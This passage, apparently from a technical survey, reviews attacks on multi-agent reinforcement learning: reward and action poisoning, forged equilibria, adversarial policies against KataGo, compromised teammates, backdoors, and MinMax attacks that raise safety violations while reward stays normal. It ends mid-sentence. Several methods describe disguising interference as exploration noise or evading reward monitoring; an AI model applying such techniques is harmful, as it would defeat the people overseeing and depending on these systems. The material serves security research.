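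$$\tilde{Q}_i(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = \mathbb{1}\left[a_i = \pi_i^{\dagger}(s)\right]R_i(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot|s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))}\left[\tilde{V}_i(s')\right]$$

The first part is the target reward if the agent follows the target and 0 otherwise. The second part is the value of what comes later, and the agent's choice does not affect which state comes next. An agent that deviates therefore loses the target reward and gains nothing. In the two-step game, cooperating at the first step no longer makes state 3 more likely, so it is worth $0 + 0.18 = 0.18$, compared with 0.38 for the target.

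The limits on loss and cost follow from the learners' regret, as they did for a single learner. Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest average reward that any agent receives for following the target, in any state and at any step. Each non-target choice costs the agent at least $R_{\min}$ compared with always following the target. If the agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, its expected number of non-target choices $N_i$ satisfies

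$$R_{\min}N_i \le \mathcal{R}(T)$$

Adding this up over $m$ agents limits the loss. Each non-target choice requires at most one changed action and a reward change of at most 1, so the limit on the cost is twice as high:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

In the first game, $m = 2$ and $R_{\min} = 0.1$. Suppose each agent's regret is at most 1,000 over 1,000,000 rounds. Then at most 20,000 of the agents' 2,000,000 combined choices, or 1%, depart from the target. The attack cost is at most 40,000. In this game it is at most 22,000, because the attacker turns every pair of actions into mutual defection, whose average reward is 0.1. Cutting that reward to 0 therefore adds only 0.1 to the cost per deviation.

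The agents could have earned a reward of 1 per round by cooperating. Under the attack they receive 0.1 from the first round, before they have learned anything, because the attacker overrides every attempt to cooperate. An attacker with this much control could get the same physical result by overriding the agents forever. But if it misleads them into choosing to defect, it soon has little left to override, so the attack takes less effort and is harder to notice. The agents would also keep defecting for a while after the attacker had left, or indefinitely if the operator froze their policies at that point.

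### What the result assumes

The calculation requires learners with sublinear regret. Liu and Lai state this requirement for any Markov game, where it is hard to meet because the other agents may keep changing their policies. The mixed attack makes learning much easier because no agent's choice affects another agent's reward or the next state. Each agent faces a stable problem of its own, in which one action always earns a higher reward. The attack therefore works by breaking the game into $m$ separate problems, and the theorem has little bearing on how learners mislead or protect one another when an attacker leaves their interaction intact.

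The target rewards must also be positive, because if one were 0, reporting 0 for the alternatives would leave a tie. If the smallest target reward were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit on the loss in the example would be 2,000,000, the total number of choices the agents make. For the target to be the only equilibrium, the agents must also be able to reach every state at every step under the target policy. Otherwise equilibria can differ in what the agents would do in states they never visit, which doesn't matter to the attacker while the attack lasts.

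Finally, the attacker needs access to the actions and rewards of all $m$ agents, but it does not need to know the environment or the learning algorithms. Whether anyone could get this access in a real system is a separate question.

### When one method is enough

Liu and Lai also give conditions under which an attacker who knows the environment can manage with one method. Changing only actions works if, in every state and at every step, some joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ is worse than the target for all agents at once:

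$$V_i^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s) > Q_i^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,\boldsymbol{a}) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Two agents with directly opposed interests never meet this condition, because whatever is worse for one is better for the other.

Where the condition holds, the attacker replaces the whole joint action whenever any agent departs from the target. It sends either the target joint action or the bad one, with a higher probability of the target when more agents have chosen their part of it. With two agents, it sends the target with probability 1/2 if neither agent chose its part and 3/4 if one did.

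In the one-step game, suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to cooperate and agent 2 to defect, which gives both a reward of 0.5. Mutual defection gives both 0.1. Under the attack, the agents appear to receive 0.5 if both follow the target, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each agent therefore gains 0.1 by following the target whatever the other does, so they give up the reward of 1 they could have had if both cooperated.

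Changing only rewards works if the attacker can fine a deviation by more than the agent could gain from it later. Let $\Delta_R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game, and $\eta$ the lead that the attacker wants to give the target. The condition is

$$R_{i,h}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - \eta \ge (H-h)\,\Delta_R$$

for every agent, state and step. In the two-step game, the largest possible fine for cooperating at the first step is 0.2, but $\Delta_R$ is 0.9, so the condition fails. It becomes harder to meet as episodes get longer. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards can differ by at most 1/9 across the whole game. Liu and Lai concede that neither condition may hold in practice.

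| Attacker changes | Limit on loss | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | $2m^2\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ | $2m^3\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Rewards only | $m\mathcal{R}(T)/\eta$ | $m^2\mathcal{R}(T)/\eta$ |
| Both | $m\mathcal{R}(T)/R_{\min}$ | $2m\mathcal{R}(T)/R_{\min}$ |

$\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in value between the target and the bad joint action. The limits for the action-only attack also require the gap at each step to be at least the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps. With ten agents and equal regret and gaps, the upper limit on cost is 100 times higher for the action-only attack, and five times higher for the reward-only attack, than for the mixed attack. Because these are upper limits, the real differences could be smaller.

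Liu and Lai tested all three attacks on the two-step game over 10,000,000 episodes. The victims used V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns from its own rewards without a central coordinator. When the target was to defect in every state, loss and cost grew linearly with the number of steps for both single-method attacks, but sublinearly for the mixed attack. All three attacks succeeded in the other test, where the target was to cooperate in states 1 and 2 and defect in state 3. That target was much less harmful because it is worth 1.91 per episode, out of a possible 2, while defecting everywhere is worth 0.38.

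### An attacker who has to find the target

In Liu and Lai's black-box version, the attacker starts with only its own reward function and no target policy. This function could be 1 minus agent $i$'s reward, to harm that agent, or the combined reward of a group, to favour that group. The loss is now the difference between the reward the attacker gets and the reward it would get under the best policy for its purpose.

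The attacker first explores for $\tau$ episodes. It overrides all actions to try out joint policies and reports a reward of 1 to every agent at every step, so the agents don't learn which actions are better. It then picks the best policy it has found and uses the mixed attack to teach it to the agents.

Exploration costs an amount proportional to $\tau$. Stopping early is also expensive, because the attacker then installs a worse policy. The shortfall per episode shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, and over $K$ episodes it adds up to about $K/\sqrt{\tau}$. The two amounts grow at the same rate if

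$$\tau = \frac{K}{\sqrt{\tau}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = K^{2/3}$$

For 10,000,000 episodes, this gives about 46,000 episodes of exploration, or 0.5% of the total. Liu and Lai prove that with this choice, both loss and cost grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$ against V-learning. The guarantee does not extend to other algorithms, and it weakens as the number of agents grows because the attacker has to explore joint actions. The shortfall grows with the square root of the number of joint actions.

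They tested this version on three simulated robots that collect empty cans. Each robot has either high or low energy, which makes eight states, and an episode has six steps. A robot with high energy can either search or wait, and waiting earns 0.4. Each robot that searches earns 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9, so three searching robots earn 0.5 each and a robot that searches alone earns 1.1. Searching drains the battery with a probability of 0.3 during the first three steps (daytime) and 0.7 during the last three (night). A robot with low energy earns only 0.2 or 0.3.

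The attacker tried either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the rewards of the other two. Over 10,000,000 episodes, the attack's loss and cost grew sublinearly, and an attacker who had to find the target did almost as well as one who knew it from the start. The result supports the theory, but the problem is small enough that a table can hold everything there is to learn about it. Liu and Lai did not test agents that use neural networks.

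### Poisoned records

An online attacker has to be present for as long as the agents learn, while an attacker who edits stored records needs access only once. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of past episodes. The attacker may change any agent's reward in any record and wants to keep the total change as small as possible.

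The attacker does not know which algorithm the agents will use, so it makes the target action dominant for every agent. Any learner that avoids dominated actions will then follow the target. For a game with a single step, the cheapest attack is the solution of

$$\min_{r^{\dagger}} \sum \left|r - r^{\dagger}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i^{\dagger}(\pi_i^{\dagger},a_{-i}) \ge R_i^{\dagger}(a_i,a_{-i}) + \iota$$

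Here $r$ and $r^{\dagger}$ are the original and altered rewards, $R_i^{\dagger}$ is agent $i$'s average altered reward for a joint action, and $\iota$ is a small margin. The condition applies to every agent, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other agents' actions. The altered rewards must stay between $-b$ and $b$. The resulting problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

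Careful learners allow for the uncertainty in their data, so the attacker must too. Suppose the records determine each average reward to within 0.1. The target's average must then exceed each alternative's by 0.2 plus the margin, so that the target is better in every game that fits the data. With several steps, the attacker works backwards from the last one and keeps an upper and a lower limit for the value of each joint action. Wu and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is still a linear program. A solution is guaranteed if the uncertainty $\rho$ about each average reward satisfies $\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho$. With ten steps ($H = 10$), rewards between −1 and 1 ($b = 1$) and a margin of 0.01 ($\iota = 0.01$), the guarantee holds for $\rho$ up to about 0.18.

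It might seem simpler to poison each agent's data separately with a method for single learners, but this can waste effort. Wu and colleagues give this example, in which the target is action 1 for both agents:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already dominant, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Agent 1 earns 3 instead of 2 by choosing it if agent 2 chooses action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 chooses action 2.

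Suppose the data contain 20 records, nine for each pair of different actions and one for each pair of equal actions. An attacker who looks at agent 1 alone sees rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and of 2 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 averages $(3 + 9 \times 1)/10 = 1.2$, and action 2 averages $(9 \times 2 + 0)/10 = 1.8$. The attacker would conclude that it has to change each agent's rewards by a total of at least 6.

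The effort is wasted only because the learners can see each other's actions in the records, as Wu and colleagues assume. A learner that saw only its own actions and rewards would also compare 1.2 with 1.8 and choose action 2, so the attacker would have good reason to change that learner's data.

The attack needs records of every joint action in every state at every step. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one is missing, no attack of this kind exists for some learners. Stored data from a real system with many agents would rarely include every joint action.

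The amount of tampering an attack requires can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the worst case it is at least proportional to $nA^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ is the number of actions available to each. This factor is 4 for two agents with two actions each and 5,120 for ten such agents. The data also grows, because it must include every joint action, so the worst-case amount of tampering per stored reward does not depend on the number of agents. The mixed attack avoids this growth because it changes only what happens while the agents learn and does not have to prepare for every combination of actions they might consider.

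### A false Nash equilibrium

If the attacker can count on the agents to compute a Nash equilibrium, it does not need to make the target dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption for two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The target only has to be better than each agent's alternatives while the other agent follows the target, so the attacker can ignore what happens when both deviate.

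This works because, in a zero-sum game, if each agent would do strictly worse by deviating alone from a pair of actions, that pair is the only equilibrium, even among policies that randomise. This is not true of games in general. The two traffic signals, for example, have two such pairs, since either signal would do strictly worse by deviating alone when both choose the main road or both choose the side street.

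Wu and colleagues illustrate the attack with rock, paper, scissors, where a win earns a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The attacker wants both agents to always play rock. The data contain one record for each of the five action pairs in which at least one agent plays rock. Two of these records conflict with the attacker's goal because they show paper beating rock. In both, the attacker changes the reward for playing paper from 1 to −0.01, a total change of 2.02. A simpler attack, which gives the worst possible reward to any agent that deviates alone, requires a total change of 4. The earlier attack through dominance is impossible with these data because four of the nine action pairs are missing.

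In a second test, with random rewards in a game of matching pennies, the new attack changed rewards by a total of 99.47 on average and the dominance attack by 198.38. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because, given the average rewards in that game, the change that creates the false equilibrium also makes the target dominant for both agents. The dominance attack's total was presumably twice as large because it altered the two agents' rewards separately. The new attack has a clearer advantage in how little data it needs. For two agents with ten actions each, it needs 19 pairs of actions in each state, while the dominance attack needs 100.

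The attacker can target only policies that don't randomise. Wu and colleagues show that a randomised policy cannot be the only equilibrium in every game that fits the data. In rock-paper-scissors with its true rewards, for example, each agent should play each move a third of the time. An attacker could not reliably make the agents play rock half the time and paper the other half, because any uncertainty in the reward estimates would change the proportions.

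### Lying about one's own rewards

An agent's best policy depends on what it expects the others to do, so an attacker can also mislead it without touching its rewards or actions. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, consider an attacker who is one of two players and spreads false information about its own rewards. The victim knows its own rewards correctly. In their example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right, with the victim's reward first:

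| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim: up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim: down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker can gain only by playing left while the victim plays up. A victim who knows this expects left and plays down, so it earns 1 and the attacker earns 0. This outcome is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. But if the attacker makes the victim believe that the attacker prefers right, the victim expects right and plays up. The attacker then plays left and earns 5, while the victim earns nothing.

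The attacker can also do this in longer games. It chooses a policy to pretend to follow and invents rewards for itself that would make this policy dominant. A victim that assumes its opponent is rational will expect the attacker to follow that policy and will choose its best response. McMahan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best such lie by working backwards from the last step. The attacker must know the victim's rewards, and both players must know how the environment works.

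The victim can protect itself by ignoring the reported rewards and choosing the policy with the best guaranteed reward. In the example, it would play up and down with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average, whatever the attacker does. This is half what it would earn against an honest opponent, and the attacker can still earn 2.5 by playing left. McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim works out its policy from the reported rewards before play begins. A victim that kept learning during play would see the attacker repeatedly play left and could switch to down.

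## What can an attacker do through one agent or its sensors?

Liu and Lai's mixed attack requires control over every agent's actions and rewards, which few attackers would have. A more plausible attacker owns one vehicle in traffic, has taken over one robot in a team, or can distort a few sensors. The victims have often finished learning before the attack, so false rewards no longer affect them and the attacker has to exploit mistakes already in their frozen policies.

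### Winning by behaving strangely

Early work looked at attacks on an agent's sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed, using policies trained on four Atari games, that an attacker with full knowledge of a policy could mislead it by altering its input. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues objected that real attackers can rarely edit what another agent sees. A pedestrian, for example, can change a self-driving car's camera image only by moving about. The researchers therefore tested whether an opponent's actions alone could mislead a victim.

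The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots. In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a football penalty and two versions of sumo wrestling, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants". The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, which means practising against earlier versions of their opponent.

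The attacker controls the opponent and can play against the victim as often as it likes, but it cannot look inside the victim's network. Because the victim's policy $\pi_{\nu}$ is frozen, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

$$T_{\alpha}(s,a_{\alpha}) = T(s,a_{\alpha},a_{\nu}), \qquad a_{\nu} \sim \pi_{\nu}(\cdot|s)$$

Here $T$ gives the next state when both players act, and $T_{\alpha}$ gives the next state as the attacker experiences it. This is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and a standard algorithm solved it in 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. Gleave and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. However, a frozen policy also cannot adapt to an attacker.

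In "You Shall Not Pass", the adversary trained as the blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The table gives the blocker's win rates.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
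| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see the adversary wins 99% of the time, even though not seeing a normal blocker makes a runner do worse. The adversary must therefore be winning through what the runner sees.

Unfamiliar behaviour was not enough to produce this effect. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in "You Shall Not Pass" and sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in the penalty game. The adversary trained for humanoid sumo, where a player that falls loses, learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than a normal opponent won. It did even worse in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary needs to manipulate many of the values its victim observes,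 and its joints supply 24 of these in humanoid sumo but 15 in ant sumo. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because the two bodies also differ in stability.

Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but by tripping the runner.

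### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

The runner was a research prototype, so its weakness might have come from poor training. Go programs were a harder test because the best of them play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an adversary that won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move. It used 4,096 per move in these games, and 64 are enough to make it superhuman. KataGo also lost all 1,048 games it played with one visit per move.

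The adversary plays Go badly by normal standards. It gets the program KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring when it is in danger of capture. Human amateurs easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack.

KataGo's developer added hand-made cyclic positions to its training. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games against a version limited to one visit, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. But with further training, the adversary won 47% of games against an updated version at 4,096 visits.

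*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies this defence and two others. The attacker is grey-box, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
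| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |

The adversary that won 91% of games used a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Training this adversary took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The other three adversaries used variants of the cyclic attack. The victim trained over nine rounds had learned to beat every earlier adversary it had met, but the adversary that beat it in 81% of games was trained with less than 5% as much compute.

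For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat this version too. They suspect self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never learn about positions that those copies avoid.

The defences gave some protection. The adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 56% as the victim's search increased from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, and attacks on a victim that searches more took more compute to train. But Go is an easy case for the defender. The adversary can make only legal moves, and the victim sees the whole board and is designed to face a hostile opponent. The attacker's one great advantage was unlimited practice against an exact copy of the victim. To practise like this, someone attacking a city's traffic signals would need a copy of the policies or a good simulator.

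### How one teammate misleads the rest

Agents in a cooperative team have learned to rely on one another, so a compromised teammate may do more harm than an open opponent. Its task is also harder, because the other agents influence both each other and the attacker. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) presents AMI, an attack for this situation.

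The attacker controls one agent but cannot choose which one. It does not know the victims' networks or rewards. It can use the full system state while training in simulation, but afterwards it has only its own observations, like any other team member.

The attacker wants its actions to change what its teammates do next. A natural measure of this is mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about a victim's next action $a_i'$ from knowing the adversary's action $a^{\alpha}$. With the current state and the victims' current actions given, it is

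$$I(a^{\alpha};a_i') = H(a_i') - H(a_i'\,|\,a^{\alpha})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trouble is that an adversary can score well on this measure by following its victims. Suppose a teammate turns left or right with equal probability. An adversary that always anticipates the turn scores 1 bit, the highest possible value for two equally likely actions, although the teammate does exactly what it would have done anyway. Li, Guo and colleagues remove the second term, which encourages this behaviour, and keep the influence that runs from the adversary to the victims.

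A team can survive many odd actions, so the attacker also needs to choose which actions the victims take. A compromised traffic signal does little harm if it makes two neighbours switch a few seconds early, but it can block the road if it makes both send their cars to the same junction. AMI therefore trains a second program, by trial and error, to make the whole team fail by picking a harmful target action for each victim at every step. The adversary learns to steer each victim towards that action.

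Li, Guo and colleagues report that AMI worked in the combat game StarCraft II and on simulated robots in which separate agents control different body parts. They also transferred the attack from simulation to physical robots, and describe this as the first successful attack on a real robot swarm.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

When one agent of a team fails, others can often compensate, and policies trained against attacks on one agent at a time learn to do this well. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this response. In the paper's StarCraft II illustration, an attack on one unit prompts others to heal or guard it, and the attacker then disrupts those helpers.

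The attack changes actions and works as follows:

1. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that has the lowest value for the team, according to the team's learned value function $Q^{tot}$.
2. It calculates how the remaining agents' own action values would shift if the learning algorithm updated them in response to this loss.
3. It selects the $m$ agents whose values shift most and replaces their actions with harmful ones over the next $t_{WP}$ steps.

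In step 2, the attacker converts each agent's values into action probabilities and measures how much they change using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the change gets larger. Suppose two helpers each start at 50% for both of their actions. If one moves to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the other moves to 90% and 10%, it is 0.51, so the attacker targets the second helper. The method uses the value function to predict which agents will help, rather than waiting to see which ones do.

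An attacker who makes $K_{WP}$ attacks per episode, each followed by $t_{WP}$ further steps of interference, interferes in $K_{WP}(t_{WP}+1)$ steps in total. Four attacks with three follow-up steps each therefore take 16 steps. To choose when to attack, Lee, Hwang and colleagues train a model of the environment on stored episodes. They use it to estimate how much value the team would lose over the whole attack sequence if it began at each of the next 20 steps. The attacker then favours the starting steps with the largest estimated losses.

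Few outsiders could carry out the Wolfpack attack, because it requires the team's value function, the state of the whole system and the ability to override whichever agents turn out to be helpers. AMI requires control of only one agent. Wolfpack is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a team's apparent robustness depends on a few helpful members, and it has also been used to train more robust teams.

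### Hiding teammates and forging messages

An attacker who cannot override the helpers may still be able to stop them from seeing who needs help. The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) splits a team into two groups. It measures how much each value in one group's observations depends on the other group's actions, and sets the most dependent values to zero. In a StarCraft II example with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, it masked 35 values. These coincided with the values that show the other seven agents, so the attack in effect made the teammates invisible. A second component changes actions so that the groups no longer coordinate.

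Masking is cruder than adding small errors to sensor readings, and an operator could look for blocks of zeros. But it resembles an ordinary failure, such as a broken camera, so a team of agents that cannot cope with masking by an attacker may not cope with a breakdown either.

Teams that communicate can also be attacked through their messages. A false warning from West can make East clear an empty road, even if the attacker has no access to East's detectors. Li, Guo and colleagues describe two such attacks from earlier research. In one, the attacker perturbs the encoded message, and in the other, an adversary learns which messages make its victims fail. Li, Guo and colleagues also note that these attacks cannot work on agents that do not communicate, and that many widely used algorithms assume no communication. Against those teams, an attacker has to send false signals through behaviour,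 as AMI does.

### Sabotage during training

The attacks described so far were tested on agents that had stopped learning. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, argues that this may exaggerate the damage, because the agents cannot adapt to the attacker. In the paper's own attack, the learner sees the corrupted experience and can adjust to it.

An attacker can interfere with the choice of actions during training. Learners need to try actions that do not look best, and this exploration adds noise to every agent's behaviour. The attacker keeps its changes within a budget so that the honest agents cannot tell them from exploration. For example, if each agent tries a random action in 5% of 1,000,000 steps, an attacker could choose the action in some of those 50,000 steps. This can keep the team from trying combinations that would have worked, without increasing the number of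 odd actions. *Model and Method* reports that such interference significantly undermined the algorithms it tested by upsetting the balance between exploring and using what the agents already know.

The objection about frozen victims matters more for systems that keep learning after deployment than for the safety-critical systems that Gleave and colleagues describe, whose operators freeze policies on purpose.

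An attacker can also use training to plant a backdoor. MARNet (2022) and BLAST (2026) do this to cooperative teams, and Zhu and colleagues describe such attacks as spreading compromised agents' influence through their benign teammates. For example, an attacker could train a backdoor into West that makes it release a stream of cars whenever a certain traffic pattern appears. East has no backdoor, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with its policy, but it would respond to the cars as it had learned to and pass the jam on to the next signal.

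### Breaking safety limits while the reward stays high

Zhu and colleagues' MinMax attack targets teams trained to keep their safety cost below a limit. It is designed to raise that cost while leaving the reward intact, whereas most attacks on teams are designed to lower the reward, which an operator can notice. The attacker slightly alters the observations of $m$ randomly chosen agents. The other agents receive accurate observations, and all policies stay fixed.

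The benign agents may resist. If one vehicle edges into a junction, for instance, the others can brake. Suppose the attacker can push its vehicle towards one of two actions, with these predicted safety costs:

| Target action | If the others carry on as before | If the others respond as well as they can |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate early** | 10 | 2 |
| **Stop in the junction** | 7 | 6 |

An attacker who ignores the response chooses to accelerate and may get only 2. An attacker who expects the best response chooses to stop and gets at least 6. The attack applies this reasoning to all compromised agents at once:

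$$\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{M}}^{*} = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{M}}}\min_{\boldsymbol{v}} Q\left(s,\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{M}},\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{U}}+\boldsymbol{v}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_j\|_2 \le \alpha\sigma_j$$

Here $\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $\boldsymbol{a}_{\mathcal{U}}$ are the actions of the compromised and benign agents, and $\boldsymbol{v}$ is the benign agents' response. $Q$ is a critic, a network trained alongside the policies to predict future totals. Agent $j$'s response may not exceed $\alpha$ times $\sigma_j$, the normal variation in its actions.

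The attack takes three steps each time the agents act:

1. With the compromised agents' target actions fixed, find the benign response that lowers the predicted total most.
2. Adjust the target actions to raise the predicted total against that response. Repeat both steps several times.
3. Search for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make their own policies choose the target actions. No observed value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

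One version, MinMax-C, uses a critic that predicts safety cost, and the other, MinMax-R, uses one that predicts reward. MinMax-R can still cause violations because the most rewarding actions often lie close to the safety limit.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a small attack on a team at its safety limit, the benign agents have some response that would cancel the rise in cost. The proof assumes that the benign agents can choose the best response to the compromised agents' actions. A frozen policy doesn't compute a best response, and it can react only when the effects appear in its next observation. The $\min$ in the formula is therefore a forecast of what the benign agents might do, and a small $\alpha$ keeps that forecast modest.

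### The hand task

The main experiment simulates two robotic hands that turn two objects around each other. Six agents control different parts of the hands. The environment charges a safety cost of 1 for every step in which one particular finger bends beyond its permitted range. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four algorithms, with $\epsilon = 0.06$. The results for MinMax-C are:

| Victim | Cost without attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Reward without attack | Reward, three agents |
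|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO-Lag** | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| **MACPO** | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| **WCMASAC** | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| **HASAC-Lag** | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

Without an attack, the MAPPO-Lag team had no violations. With three agents' observations altered, its safety cost rose to 21.4 and its reward rose by 7.9. The reward under attack varied by about 37 in either direction, so an operator who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong, but would notice the attack at once by measuring the finger's position separately.

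Ordinary robustness tests would also have missed the problem. Random noise of the same size left the MAPPO-Lag team's safety cost at 0.0, whether it affected one, two or three agents. An attack that makes the agents' actions as different as possible from normal also left the safety cost at 0.0.

The min-max step contributes less than these figures suggest, and most of the damage seems to come from the cost critic, which predicts which actions are unsafe. A simpler attack that uses the same critic but doesn't account for the benign agents' response raised the MAPPO-Lag team's cost to 18.6. Zhu and colleagues compared each version of MinMax with its simpler counterpart across the four victims and three attack sizes. MinMax had the higher average cost in all 24 comparisons, but in seven of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

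In a second task, six agents controlled parts of a running robot that had to avoid moving obstacles. The safety cost again rose with the number of compromised agents for all four victims, and MinMax-R did the most damage. When random noise affected more agents, the reward often collapsed, which would have revealed the interference.

The driving task has six agents at a four-way junction without traffic lights. The safety cost depends on time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds. Vehicles that are far apart add nothing, while a nearby pair adds to the cost when its time to collision is below a threshold. If the threshold were 3 seconds, a nearby pair 1 second from collision would add 2 times a small constant. The safety cost includes near misses as well as crashes.

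Here the attacker altered the observations of a single vehicle by at most 0.04. Although there were no other compromised agents to coordinate with, choosing a target action and then searching for a sensor error that would produce it still led to a higher cost than the simpler attacks did. The effect was strongest when $\alpha$ was between 0.04 and 0.06. Accounting for the benign response also brought the forecast closer to what the other vehicles did in the next step. Collusion between vehicles is a separate threat, which belongs with the evidence on road traffic.

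### Does the damage grow with the square of the number of agents?

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attack on $m$ agents in one step can raise the expected safety cost:

$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ measures how sharply an agent's action probabilities can change with its observations, $c$ limits one agent's influence on the cost, and $p(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any joint action. The paper takes the $m^2$ as a sign that compromising more agents could matter more than further distorting each one's observations.

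The $m^2$ comes from multiplying two bounds that are each proportional to $m$. Altering $m$ agents' observations can shift the team's joint action probabilities by up to $mL\epsilon$. Changing $m$ agents' actions can change the predicted cost by up to $mB$, where $B = c\,(p(s) + \gamma/(1-\gamma))$ is the most that one agent can change it. Multiplying the bounds treats every shift in probability as if it led to the worst change by all $m$ agents.

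The same assumptions give a tighter limit. Start with the normal policies and switch the compromised agents to their altered behaviour one at a time. Each switch shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$, and that agent's action can change the predicted cost by at most $B$, whatever the others do. Each switch therefore adds at most $2L\epsilon B$, and all of them together add at most

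$$2m\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This limit grows in proportion to $m$. For three agents, it is a third of the original limit. Two compromised agents can still do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, because each alone may do much less than its maximum. But the theorem is no reason to expect damage to grow with the square of their number.

The measurements do not show damage growing with the square of the number of attacked agents either. Under a square law, the costs for the MAPPO-Lag team with one, two and three attacked agents would be 8.3, 33.2 and 74.7. The measured costs were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4. Across the four victims, the increase over the normal cost was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large with three agents as with one, whereas a square law would make it nine times as large. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only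 an upper limit. The costs also vary a lot between episodes (21.4 has a standard deviation of 9.6), so they do not establish any other law. Larger sensor errors did not always do more damage, although the limit grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

For a whole episode, the limit can be too loose to be of use. It allows an increase equal to the one-step limit, taken at its highest over all states, times

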